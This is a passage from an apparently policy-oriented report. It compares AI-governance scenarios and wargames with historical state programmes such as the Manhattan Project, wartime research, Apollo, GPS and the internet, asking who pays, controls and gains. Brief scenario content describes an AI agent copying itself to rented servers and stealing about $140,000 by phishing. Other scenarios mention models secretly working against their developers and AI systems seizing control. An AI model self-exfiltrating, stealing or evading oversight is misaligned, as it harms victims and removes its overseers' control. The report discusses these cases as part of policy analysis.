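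The interviewers asked what would probably happen if the US government took over AI, for example by nationalising the compute needed for training. The report summarises the interviews by theme and does not give the answers to this question. One theme is strong disagreement about who should build AGI. Some interviewees wanted a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, while others wanted the United States and a few trusted partners to stay permanently ahead.

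### A secret project and a closed zone

RAND's scenarios are about a page long each. *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five much longer scenarios with two endings each. They include invented companies and a timeline. The "Arms Race" scenario combines state-led development, nationalist rivalry and enclaves.

In mid-2026, an American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The president responds by forming a secret partnership between the government and the three leading AI companies. They will work in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Only about 200 trusted employees and officials know about the partnership. The companies mislead their other staff and direct them towards commercial products.

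China soon finds out. Its government merges the country's AI companies into a consortium, stops them from publishing weights, pools their compute and plans to move researchers to a new AI zone near the Three Gorges Dam. It also orders the chipmaker SMIC to prioritize AI chips over phone chips. In 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of several American models with an insider's help. The theft closes the capability gap for a while, but China struggles to run the models efficiently on its own chips.

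In the scenario, the project stays secret from Americans for longer than from China. The US government and the companies deny that it exists, and European intelligence eventually uncovers it. By mid-2027 everyone knows about both national programmes, but executives and officials tell Congress very little, and protests achieve nothing. This part of the story is believable, and Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to notice such a programme from signs that ordinary voters do not track.

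In the scenario, the AI race harms Europe, which has no say in it. The United States gives the European Union no warning before it blocks European firms from selling chipmaking tools and spare parts to China. When the president of the European Commission criticises the race, the United States threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements.

In the scenario by Özcan and colleagues, ordinary users lose access gradually. Commercial AI does well at first, and companies that adopt it automate much of their office work. Entry-level programmers are the first to lose their jobs, while most of the gains go to software, finance and a few rich economies. New releases then become rare, and people suspect that governments are keeping the best models for themselves. Özcan and colleagues do not explain who owns the models that the project produces or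 how the government pays the companies.

In the scenario, the United States is close to superhuman AI by 2028. China proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to its actions over Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. In the "Hot War" ending, China invades Taiwan, automated systems escalate the fighting within seconds, and each side bombs the other's data centres. In the "Multipolar World" ending, China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the two countries agree to a limited truce.

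The truce hurts civilians because it leads governments to severely restrict commercial AI. Companies now want to sell models that only the government could use before, but developers have learned to improve a model with computing work that looks just like normal customer use, so inspectors cannot tell a business from a weapons programme. In the release example in the previous section, a treaty made release more attractive. "Multipolar World" shows how a treaty could have the opposite effect by making AI sales look suspicious. How often this would happen depends on whether inspectors could distinguish training from use, a technical question that no scenario can answer.

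The European Union gains the most political influence from the truce. It helps run the inspections, then wins permission to develop its own advanced AI by arguing that it cannot monitor technology it does not understand. The world ends up with three blocs that inspect one another.

The US presidential election of November 2028 falls in the middle of this ending, but the story never mentions it. This is a large omission for a study of political power, because readers don't learn whether voters blame the president for the secret project or whether a successor could shut it down.

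### When companies hold the power

In "Big AI", another of the Centre's scenarios, the government leaves private companies in charge. Export controls hold China back, European plans stall, and mergers and the high cost of training leave three American companies with about 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. By then, concern about misuse and pressure from investors have led the companies to keep their best models closed, so people can use them only as customers.

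One ending, "The Agent Economy", describes the distribution of income more fully than anything in RAND's study. By 2029 AI does about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy. Profits and share prices rise sharply, and consumer goods become much cheaper. People who own capital or have skills that machines lack become richer. Unemployment rises, especially among graduates who thought their education would protect them. These outcomes roughly match the labour example in the section on economic theory.

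The other ending, "Silicon Blackmail", is about political control. The European Union proposes stricter rules on training data. The three companies warn that they would have to reduce their services or leave Europe, and the EU backs down because too many European businesses depend on them. Several American states then try to require audits of AI used for hiring and lending, and the companies threaten to leave those states too. No state wants to be the only one without AI. Elections continue, but governments avoid passing laws that the companies might punish.

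The threat works only if the three companies act together. Suppose the European market is worth 30 and each company earns 10 from it. If two of them leave, the third could stay, obey the new rules and earn up to 30. Özcan and colleagues say that the companies coordinate and that competition law proves too weak to stop them, but do not explain why none of them acts alone. The threat would be much more believable if there were only one supplier.

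In the scenario "Arms Race", the US government threatens to withdraw American AI from Europe. In "Silicon Blackmail", the companies make almost the same threat. A country that depends on foreign AI may therefore care less about whether a state or a company controls that AI than about whether it could find a substitute. American citizens are in a different position, because they can vote out the government but not the companies.

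Private companies do not always release their best models either. In "Take-off", a faster scenario by the same team, the American and Chinese governments support their leading companies instead of setting up state-run projects. Officials join the boards of American AI companies, and the National Security Agency vets researchers. In 2027 the leading American company keeps its newest model for its own research, partly because customers would use up scarce computing capacity. Later that year it publishes the weights of another model, which is five months out of date. The company behaves much as a secretive state would because it, too, values its lead very highly.

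### A treaty that shares the income

The most generous future in the set is "Licensed Utopia", an ending of the scenario "Diplomacy". It begins with an accident in which a company's AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, before anyone shuts it down. The sum is small, but the incident frightens the public, and governments start to cooperate.

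In one scenario, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in late 2031. Companies may freely build models up to a set level of capability, which treaty members can raise each year by a supermajority vote. To build more capable models, a company needs a licence and must accept inspections and pay a fee and a 25% AI tax. Member countries share the revenue according to population and development needs. Economic growth in developed countries rises to 4–5% a year, and the world economy later grows at 7% a year.

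A few licensed companies still end up with a lot of power. For a time, the newest models run only in a few secure data centres, which the companies share with defence departments, so consumers pay very high prices for limited access. Unemployment rises in places with weak labour protections, and governments turn from retraining workers to redistributing wealth. Unsurprisingly, one country outside the treaty tries to steal a model, since it receives neither the technology nor the tax revenue.

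Özcan and colleagues do not say what the 25% tax applies to. A company with sales of 1,000 and profits of 200 would pay 250, more than its entire profit, if the tax fell on sales, but only 50 if it fell on profits.

The scenario also depends on a scientific breakthrough. In 2029 researchers learn to detect when an AI system is deceptive, and within six months they can reliably stop models from secretly working against their developers. Without those discoveries, the scenario leads to "Unstable Pause", in which the United States and China keep their best models from the public, then allow limited use on approved scientific projects inside closed government facilities. Both militaries treat this as a chance to get ahead.

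### Forecasts of a government programme

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) includes "US Government Takeover" among four possible futures. In that scenario, fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to nationalise or tightly regulate AI, and the United States and selected partners such as the United Kingdom gain a monopoly on computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Other governments start their own programmes to avoid being left behind. Countries that cannot build AI or bring it into their workforces suffer economically.

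That early RAND paper contradicts itself by also arguing that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, because data and computing power were widely available. If they were, a government could hardly monopolise them. Such a monopoly now looks more feasible than the paper's analysis suggested, since five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. The experts consulted for the paper also agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. China has not overtaken the United States, but the Cipher Brief estimates that it is now close behind.

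Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay went further and predicted such a programme, but two years later none is publicly known. The June 2026 directive imposed much narrower control than either work described.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also aimed to predict events accurately. They wrote one detailed story with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They stressed that they were not recommending either ending. Anyone can check a forecast with dates, but people easily misread the date in the title. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when they published, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Both can be true if, for example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, but puts half the probability after 2030. Someone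 who took 2027 as the expected date would misunderstand that forecast, and the absence of AGI in 2027 would not refute it.

### Who gains and who rules in each scenario

The table compares the scenarios that describe who would hold the technology. "Not stated" means that the story does not address the question.

| Scenario | Who directs AI | Who can use the best models | Who gets the income | Who can remove the rulers |
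|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Government Takeover (2023) | US government and chosen partners | Not stated for ordinary users | Countries able to build and adopt AI | Not stated |
| Coalition of Democracies | Companies and laboratories, under US and European rules | Firms, universities and agencies in allied countries | The United States and its allies, with no split among their people | Not stated |
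| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, with large firms | Each side and countries that depend on it | Not stated | Not stated |
| The New '90s | US government with companies | American companies, and others if Washington agrees | The United States first, then whomever Washington chooses | Not stated |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Chinese government | China, with some technology for partner countries | China, while many Americans lose work | In China, surveillance makes opposition much harder |
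| The AGI Coup | AI systems outside human control | Not stated | Not stated, but policy serves the AI systems | Nobody |
| Arms Race | US and Chinese governments with leading firms | Project insiders, armies and intelligence agencies | Mostly software, finance and a few rich economies | Not stated |
| Multipolar World | Three blocs that inspect each other | Very few civilians | Not stated, but markets crash | Not stated |
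| The Agent Economy | Three American companies | Paying customers | Owners of capital and people with scarce skills, plus consumers through lower prices | Not stated |
| Silicon Blackmail | Three American companies | Paying customers | Not stated | Voters can replace governments, which cannot control the companies |
| Licensed Utopia | A few licensed companies, under a treaty | Limited at first, then wider as the treaty allows | The companies, with a 25% tax shared among treaty states | Not stated for governments; treaty states can suspend new licences |

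RAND's scenarios mostly treat a country as if it had a single income. That is enough to show that the United States might gain relative to China, but a country can become richer while most of its people become poorer. The Centre's stories are better on this point because they sometimes distinguish between workers, owners and consumers.

The last column has the most serious gap. None of the scenarios in which the US government directs AI ("US Government Takeover", "The New '90s" and "Arms Race") explains whether citizens could still remove that government, although political theorists see the loss of that power as the main danger of a single project. These studies therefore provide little evidence either way on whether an American programme would stay accountable.

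### How the writers chose these futures

The Centre for Future Generations has published an unusually open account of how its team built the scenarios. The team began with 25 factors that might shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the United States is less than a year ahead of China, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. The published study has five scenarios.

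None of the nine questions covers who owns AI companies, how governments tax them or who receives the profits. The team considered large job losses and rapid adoption by more than a billion people, but left both out of the core list because it saw them as consequences of other factors. The writers therefore added the different distributions of income when they filled in the details of the stories. The method explored different paths for technology and rivalry, but not different ways of sharing the gains.

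Some of the exclusions also matter for a debate about secrecy. The team left out futures in which very powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and thought misuse was more relevant to policy; they did not exclude the harmless version because it was unlikely. One ending of the slow-progress scenario, "A Bright Winter", does have useful and mostly harmless open models, but they are much less capable. The absence of harmless outcomes for very powerful open models is therefore not evidence that such models lead to disaster, because the team excluded those outcomes at the start.

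The team also ruled out an arms race in which AI does not greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would treat AI as a top security priority only if it did. This seems too strict, because governments might race if they believe such AI is coming, whether or not it arrives. A national race that never produced superhuman AI would waste a lot of money and keep useful models from the public, but the Centre's study has no scenario in which that happens.

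Several groups of writers describe a secret American project or a Chinese effort to pool resources, but they did not work independently. The Centre's team drew on an earlier essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team, and met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise each other's drafts. Pavel and colleagues cite both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner in their 2025 study. The feedback probably made the stories more consistent, but it also makes five similar stories much weaker evidence than five separate forecasts would be.

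### Putting officials in the room

Unlike written scenarios, exercises let people other than the author make the decisions. RAND has built a series of exercises around a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Players take the roles of committee members, with one leading the discussion as National Security Advisor. They consider options from their staffs and agree on a recommendation to the president.

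Each game lasts about two hours. Girven, who works at RAND, reports 52 runs of nine different crises, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The runs totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per game. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the organisation has now run hundreds of these simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

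The players first had to decide whether to believe the intelligence on China's timetable and the company's claims about its model. Intelligence agencies might have misjudged the timetable, and a company asking for help has an obvious reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Participants wanted the government to have enough expertise of its own to check such claims quickly. Without it, officials would have to rely on the company's own evidence when deciding whether to help it.

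Many players were willing to help AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and identified ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The main findings do not mention any public stake, price limit or guaranteed access in return. If a real government acted the same way, taxpayers would bear part of the cost of development while the company kept the rents. The government would probably gain influence over the company, but that influence would not by itself bring in money for the public.

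The players disagreed about what to do next. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about AI itself were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

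Those procedures are slow partly because they give other people a chance to object. An official who believes the country has only weeks to act will see consultation with Congress or a legal review as a delay that might lose the race. "Two Moonshots" therefore suggests one way a democratic government could concentrate power without anyone planning a coup. The belief that the winner takes everything would be enough to convince officials that the usual checks are not worth the delay.

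This evidence is suggestive but limited. The main findings omit how many players supported each recommendation. At RAND's average of about 13 players per game, the six runs would have had roughly 80 seats. Everyone plays an American official, so the exercise cannot show how China would respond, or whether courts, legislators or foreign customers would push back. The crisis also begins with a Chinese programme, which encourages players to think of a race before they hear from the company. RAND could test how much this matters by running half the games without the first turn and comparing the recommendations.

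*AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, urged governments to prepare for the possibility that someone will develop AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also warned that some nations could decline economically and militarily if they adopted AI too slowly or inadequately. A country without a leading AI industry might gain more from reliable access to foreign models than from its own programme, but the scenarios about Europe show how easily a supplier could cut off that access.

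## Historical evidence from single state programmes

The programmes in those scenarios are untested, but people who want a central AI programme often point to the US government's atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes as proof that a determined state can succeed. The economists Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that those who look to the war for a template often cite the Manhattan Project and overlook the broader research effort it grew out of.

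Famous programmes are a biased sample. Suppose a government starts ten programmes that cost 100 each, and two return 400 each while the other eight return nothing. The government has spent 1,000 to get 800, but anyone who remembers only the two successes will think such programmes return four times their cost. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, a programme few people cite as a model. President Kennedy cancelled it before the bomber flew.

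We also cannot observe what would have happened without a programme. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, 78% of its leading physicists were already involved in military research, and they would otherwise have worked on something else. Companies might also have developed radar on their own, but later. For wartime research and Apollo, economists have partly addressed this problem by comparing places that received a lot of the money with places that received little. For the atomic programme, GPS and the internet, the history mostly shows who held what, and we can only guess what would have happened otherwise.

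For each programme it helps to ask who paid, who owned the results, who could use them, when secrecy ended and who gained.

### The atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project cost American taxpayers about $2 billion at the time, and almost none of them knew about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about the project's plants but stopped when the secretary of war asked him to. A few congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944 and got the money approved without debate. Truman received his first full briefing almost two weeks after he became president. Most legislators did not know what they were funding, so they could not have known to cut off the money if the project went wrong, as defenders of a public AI project count on the legislature to do.

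Private firms did much of the work on the American atomic bomb without owning the results. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The first research contracts on atomic fission let contractors keep their patents, but once a bomb looked possible, the government changed the terms so that it would own them.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime control into a peacetime monopoly. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed Senate approval, owned all fissile material and nearly every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material. Information about either was secret from the moment it existed unless the Commission released it, even if a scientist had worked it out alone. Congress also gave itself more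 oversight than it had during the war, through a joint committee of both houses that the Commission had to keep informed.

This secrecy did little to protect the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and other spies had already passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. The rules did more to restrict American companies and the British.

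Britain merged its bomb research into the American project under the 1943 Quebec Agreement. Churchill even accepted that the US president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war. The 1946 Act ended nearly all cooperation. Within six months Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. Britain might have wanted a bomb anyway, for status or as insurance. But it paid again for knowledge it had helped to create, like the foreign government in the price example that builds a second supplier because it cannot rely on the first.

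The government also chose to share some of the benefits of this monopoly. On 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, the government laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee delivered its first radioactive isotope for civilian use to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Thousands of cheap shipments to hospitals and laboratories followed.

Nuclear electricity took much longer, because no American company could own a reactor until Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The act let private firms build and run reactors under licence, gave them access to more technical information and allowed ordinary patents on civilian inventions. The government still owned the fuel for another ten years.

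Few companies wanted to build a reactor they could not insure. In 1957 a study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion of property damage, while private insurers would cover at most $60 million per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million. After a $7 billion accident, victims could have recovered eight cents for each dollar of damage. No American reactor accident has caused close to that much damage, so the promise cost the treasury very little, but people who lived near the plants were not compensated for the risk they bore.

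General Electric and Westinghouse had learned to build reactors on government contracts, and they went on to sell most of the country's early commercial plants. Congress had anticipated this advantage and for several years allowed the Commission to force the owner of an important patent to license it to competitors, but a licence could not transfer what the two companies' engineers had learned by doing the work. Their head start did not guarantee excess profits, however. In the 1960s both companies sold a series of plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them.

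### Wartime research and its patents

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed American civilian research on weapons and military medicine. It spent over $536 million (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). Its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, had direct access to President Roosevelt. The office contracted with companies and universities for work on radar, penicillin, rockets and many other projects, including the fission research that became the Manhattan Project.

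The first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best researchers at cost, often in fields where they had already spent a lot of their own money. Under that clause the government could have licensed a company's invention to its competitors and denied the company a licence.

After long negotiations, Bush's officials wrote a clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent its inventions. The government sought a free licence for all its purposes but got one only for military use. Officials kept the original clause for medical research and for work that relied heavily on public equipment and staff, such as that of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Gross and Sampat, industrial firms generally kept their patents, while the government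 took patents from universities and in sensitive fields such as nuclear energy.

A company could charge civilians for an invention that taxpayers had funded. Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, objected to this and to the concentration of contracts in big business and a few universities. Ten states received about 90% of the spending. For peacetime, Kilgore wanted public ownership of patents, wide publication of results and money spread across the country. Vannevar Bush wanted scientists to allocate the money to whoever did the best research.

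*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) provides the best evidence on what followed. Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting patents to counties and fields of technology. They define a "cluster" as one field in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. They measure the agency's involvement by the share of a cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that it funded. The agency funded 45.5% of communications patents in Middlesex and 0.7% of patents across all fields in Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago.

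They then follow the clusters from 1930 to 1970 with an equation that is, in outline,

log(patents) = β × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect,

where β can differ from year to year. The cluster effect removes permanent differences, such as Middlesex having always had more inventors than most places. The year effect removes whatever happened to every cluster at once, such as a national boom. What remains is whether clusters with more OSRD money grew faster than clusters with less.

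Before 1940, patenting in the clusters that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) later funded heavily was not growing faster than elsewhere, which suggests that its director, Vannevar Bush, did not simply pick places that were already taking off. He also had little reason to consider what would sell decades later. His officials funded whatever might help win the war, and put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because they thought such rockets would come too late. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew faster than in other clusters. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

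As these clusters grew, established firms moved in from other counties and fields, new firms appeared, and the largest patent holder's share of a typical heavily funded cluster shrank, so the wartime contractors do not account for the growth. The growth also occurred in clusters where the government funded little research after the war. Keeping a wartime patent evidently did not let a company control the industry that developed around it.

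Secrecy also ended quickly in most fields. Staff of the MIT radar laboratory stayed on after the war to write up their work, which a commercial publisher sold to the public in 28 volumes. Gross and Sampat's study does not isolate the effect of these volumes, but they must have helped engineers who had never held an OSRD contract.

Gross and Sampat find that county electrical industries linked to OSRD patents had about 90% more employment in 1980 than county industries with no such patents. They treat this figure cautiously because they have no comparable employment data from before the war. Some of the jobs may also have moved from other counties. If a radar firm moves 500 jobs from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two places widens by 1,000 jobs, but national employment stays the same.

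To see whether the country as a whole gained, they compare patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50% more than it did in the other two countries. Some of that gap surely reflects the war, since Germany had bombed Britain and occupied France. Britain had also given the Americans its most valuable radar component, the cavity magnetron, in 1940, so part of the later American success came from a British invention.

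Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to worry about concentration. OSRD money increased competition within the favoured clusters and widened the gap between them and everywhere else. They doubt that their numbers apply directly to a new programme, because research is now far larger and more international than in 1940, and because many later attempts to create regional technology centres have disappointed. Patents are also a poor measure of income. The study shows where inventors and firms did well, but not how the gains were divided between wages, profits and cheaper products.

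### Apollo

In the early 1960s the US government set out to develop space technology as it had developed radar, but mostly in public. Congress had created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending.

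Most of that money went to private companies. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, disliked adding people to the government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the economy. By 1965 NASA had about 34,000 employees, while its contractors had about 377,000 people working on its projects. The ten largest contractors received nearly 70% of the money awarded in contracts that year. Members of Congress complained that most of the contract money went to a handful of states, and NASA replied that it chose contractors for their competence.

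The government owned inventions made under NASA contracts by default, although NASA's head could waive its rights for a contractor. Officials granted waivers more and more freely in the 1970s, and almost automatically by the early 1980s. The law that created NASA also required it to publish its results as widely as it could. A company that wanted to use NASA's findings was therefore in a much better position than one that wanted to build a reactor in 1950.

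Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, asked whether NASA's spending made manufacturing grow. They could not just compare places that won contracts with places that did not, because NASA looked for firms that were already good at the relevant technology, and those firms might have grown anyway. They needed a list of space technologies that did not depend on NASA's choices, so they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They measured how similar the technical terms in American patents from before 1958 were to those in the reports, and classed a local industry as having high space capability if its patents scored above the median.

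They then compared high-capability and low-capability places, space industries and other industries, and the years before and after the race began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 1958 space industries grew by 50% in high-capability places and 30% elsewhere, while other industries grew by 12% and 7%. Space industries grew by 20 points more in the high-capability places, but 5 of those points might reflect something that helped every industry there. They would attribute the remaining 15 points to the space race. The actual data cover 86 urban counties and 19 industries from 1947 to 1992.

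Output, employment and investment grew in the space industries of high-capability places. Each $100 of NASA contracts raised local manufacturing output, net of materials costs, by about $160. Kantor and Whalley's model of migration and trade between places suggests that the national effect was close to the local one. Inventors moved to the places that received contracts, so those places could have gained at the expense of others, but in the model the losses and gains elsewhere roughly cancelled out.

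A return of $160 on $100 is similar to the estimates Kantor and Whalley cite for ordinary government purchases, which are around $180 in one study and up to $200 in another. They also found no sign that NASA's technology made neighbouring factories more productive. These results count against the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that NASA's skill at coordinating research and the urgency of the mission gave Apollo unusually high returns. Kantor and Whalley called the economic effects "meaningful" in their 2023 working paper but "only modest" in the published version, *Moonshot* (2025). In a statement from Florida State University (2026), Kantor describes the geopolitical benefits as real and the economic ones as much more targeted than people assume.

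The method compares factories near NASA contractors with other factories, so it would miss any benefit that reached all of them equally. If Apollo made computer chips cheaper and every factory in the country became 2% more productive, the comparison would show no effect. Kantor and Whalley accept that their estimates of technological benefits are probably too low, since they also leave out universities, NASA's own research centres, foreign countries and everything outside manufacturing.

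Even so, the contrast with wartime research is striking. Part of it may be due to different measures, since patents can rise without any change in a factory's output per worker. The technology probably mattered too. Wartime engineers opened up whole fields of electronics with obvious civilian uses, and they had to produce their devices in bulk. NASA often combined existing technologies or sped up their development. It also wanted a few machines built perfectly at almost any price, which takes skills that are of little use in making consumer goods such as washing machines.

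### GPS and the internet

The US Defense Department began building the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 to guide its own forces. Taxpayers paid for the satellites, and the government still owns and runs them. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS without charge once it was ready. The government published the format of the civilian signal, so any company could build a receiver. It also deliberately limited that signal's accuracy to about 100 metres so that enemies could not aim weapons with it. When President Clinton ended this restriction in May 2000, civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold.

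*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), from the American research institute RTI International, estimates that GPS brought private users in the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017, most of it after 2010. The researchers used interviews and surveys to work out what each of ten sectors would have used if GPS had not existed, and counted only the advantage of GPS over that alternative. For example, if a surveyor needs 10 hours with GPS and 14 with older methods, the benefit is four hours of work.

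About half of this total comes from telecommunications, because mobile phone networks use the satellites' clocks to synchronise their signals. That half is also the easiest to doubt. Without GPS, phone companies that needed precise timing would have had a strong reason to pay for a substitute, and the better that substitute would have been, the less GPS was worth. The total does not show how the gains were split between phone companies' profits and their customers, and it leaves out everyone abroad. Yet even a tenth of the estimate would be large compared with the roughly one or two billion dollars a year the government spends on the system.

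The internet began with government funding and later passed to private companies. A US Defense Department research agency paid for ARPANET, a network that connected its first computers in 1969, and for the rules that let separate networks exchange data. Its researchers published an early version of those rules in 1974. The rules have always been free to use. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation built a faster network for universities and banned purely commercial traffic from it. Congress loosened that restriction in 1992, and in 1995 the Foundation shut the network down and left the traffic to private carriers.

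The government kept no stake in those carriers and collected no royalties on the rules. Anyone could start a website or an online shop without permission, but they had to buy a connection at whatever price the local carriers charged. In a town with one carrier, part of what users might have gained from a free public invention went to that carrier as rent.

### Who took the risk and who took the profit

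Mariana Mazzucato's 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State* traces much of what makes an iPhone smart, including GPS, the internet, the touchscreen and the voice assistant, to government-funded research. She argues that the public funded this work when it was likely to fail, and that companies such as Apple invested once the risk had fallen and kept the profit. She proposes that governments take shares or royalties in what they fund, so that the rare successes can pay for the failures.

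In a made-up example, a government funds five programmes at 100 each, and only one succeeds. Companies earn 1,000 in profit from it, and users gain 3,000 in consumer surplus. A 20% tax on the profit brings in 200, which leaves the treasury 300 short of what it spent. If the government had also held a tenth of the shares, it would have received another 80. Mazzucato is right that the treasury made a loss while the companies did very well, but the public also includes the users, who gained six times what all five programmes cost.

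Her critics argue along these lines, and the historical record gives them some support. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the gains, which means nearly all of them went to other people. Wages and sales in the new industries also bring in taxes. Companies took risks of their own, and many of their handheld computers failed. A list of the technologies inside a successful phone also leaves out the public research that led nowhere.

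The reply is weaker when a company has few rivals and can keep its prices high, or when it moves its profits to a country with lower taxes. It also assumes that the people who gain are the people who paid, but Brazilians use GPS without having paid for the satellites, and some Americans whose taxes helped pay for them died before they could use it. A government usually has the most bargaining power before it hands over its money, so Mazzucato's advice would apply to the help that players in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise offered AI companies, even if she exaggerates the state's part in the iPhone.

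### Ownership or the terms of release

| Programme | Who paid | Who owned the results | Who could use them | When access opened | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Taxpayers, who also backed the accident cover | The government, and partly firms after 1954 | The military and, for isotopes, hospitals; power companies later | Isotopes in 1946, reactors in 1954; weapon designs are still secret | The state, patients, and contractors with reactor experience |
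| Wartime research | Taxpayers | Mostly firms for industrial work, the government for universities, medicine and fission | The military, then civilian firms | Soon after 1945 in most fields | Firms and workers in the funded clusters, including many newcomers |
| Apollo | Taxpayers | The government, unless it waived its rights | NASA, and anyone who found its published results useful | Mostly open from the start | Contractors and workers in a few industries |
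| GPS | Taxpayers | The government | Anyone with a receiver | Promised in 1983, at full accuracy from 2000 | Users everywhere, and firms that build on the signal |
| Internet | Taxpayers, then private carriers | Nobody owns the rules; carriers own the networks | Researchers, then anyone with a connection | Rules in 1974, commercial traffic in the early 1990s | Users, carriers and online companies |

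Ownership alone explains little of the variation in this table. The government owned both the reactors of 1950 and the GPS satellites of 2000, but the public could use GPS while almost nobody outside the state could use the reactors. Access differed even under a single owner in the same years, when the Atomic Energy Commission shipped isotopes to hospitals but kept companies away from reactors. Private firms owned many of the patents from wartime research, yet newcomers still did well in the places where those firms had worked.

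Differences between the technologies explain part of the contrast. Reactors are expensive and dangerous and GPS receivers are not, so governments had good reason to treat them differently. Apollo is also a warning against expecting too much from openness, since people who are free to use a technology still need a reason to want it. NASA published a great deal, but Kantor and Whalley could not detect any benefit to neighbouring factories.

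The records that Gross and Sampat collected may allow a better test, because they list the patent clause and security classification of each OSRD contract. With enough similar contracts, researchers could compare publicly owned inventions with privately owned ones, and secret work with open work, within a single programme. Gross and Sampat's main estimates do not separate these groups. Until someone makes these comparisons, the evidence favours the terms of release as the better explanation of who could use a technology and how much users gained from it.

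Ownership mattered more for who could change those terms later. Because the US government owned the GPS satellites, it could degrade the civilian signal for years, and it could still deny the signal to a region in wartime. It could not have withdrawn the internet's protocols, since everyone already had a copy. A state AI programme that kept its models on its own servers could degrade or deny access in the same way, but would lose that power if it published the weights.

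## Historical evidence from rival national programmes and enclaves

Rivalry gives foreign buyers an alternative supplier, which helped them in the price examples as long as the rivals competed for the same customers. It also makes each country pay to repeat work that others have already done, and it tempts governments to exclude outsiders. Economists have measured several rival programmes well enough to say roughly who gained, and the Intelsat satellite system is an example of countries pooling their effort instead. These are a few memorable cases, chosen with the same bias as the American ones, so they are better evidence of how a programme can share or hoard its gains than of how often it will.

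### Soviet science cities

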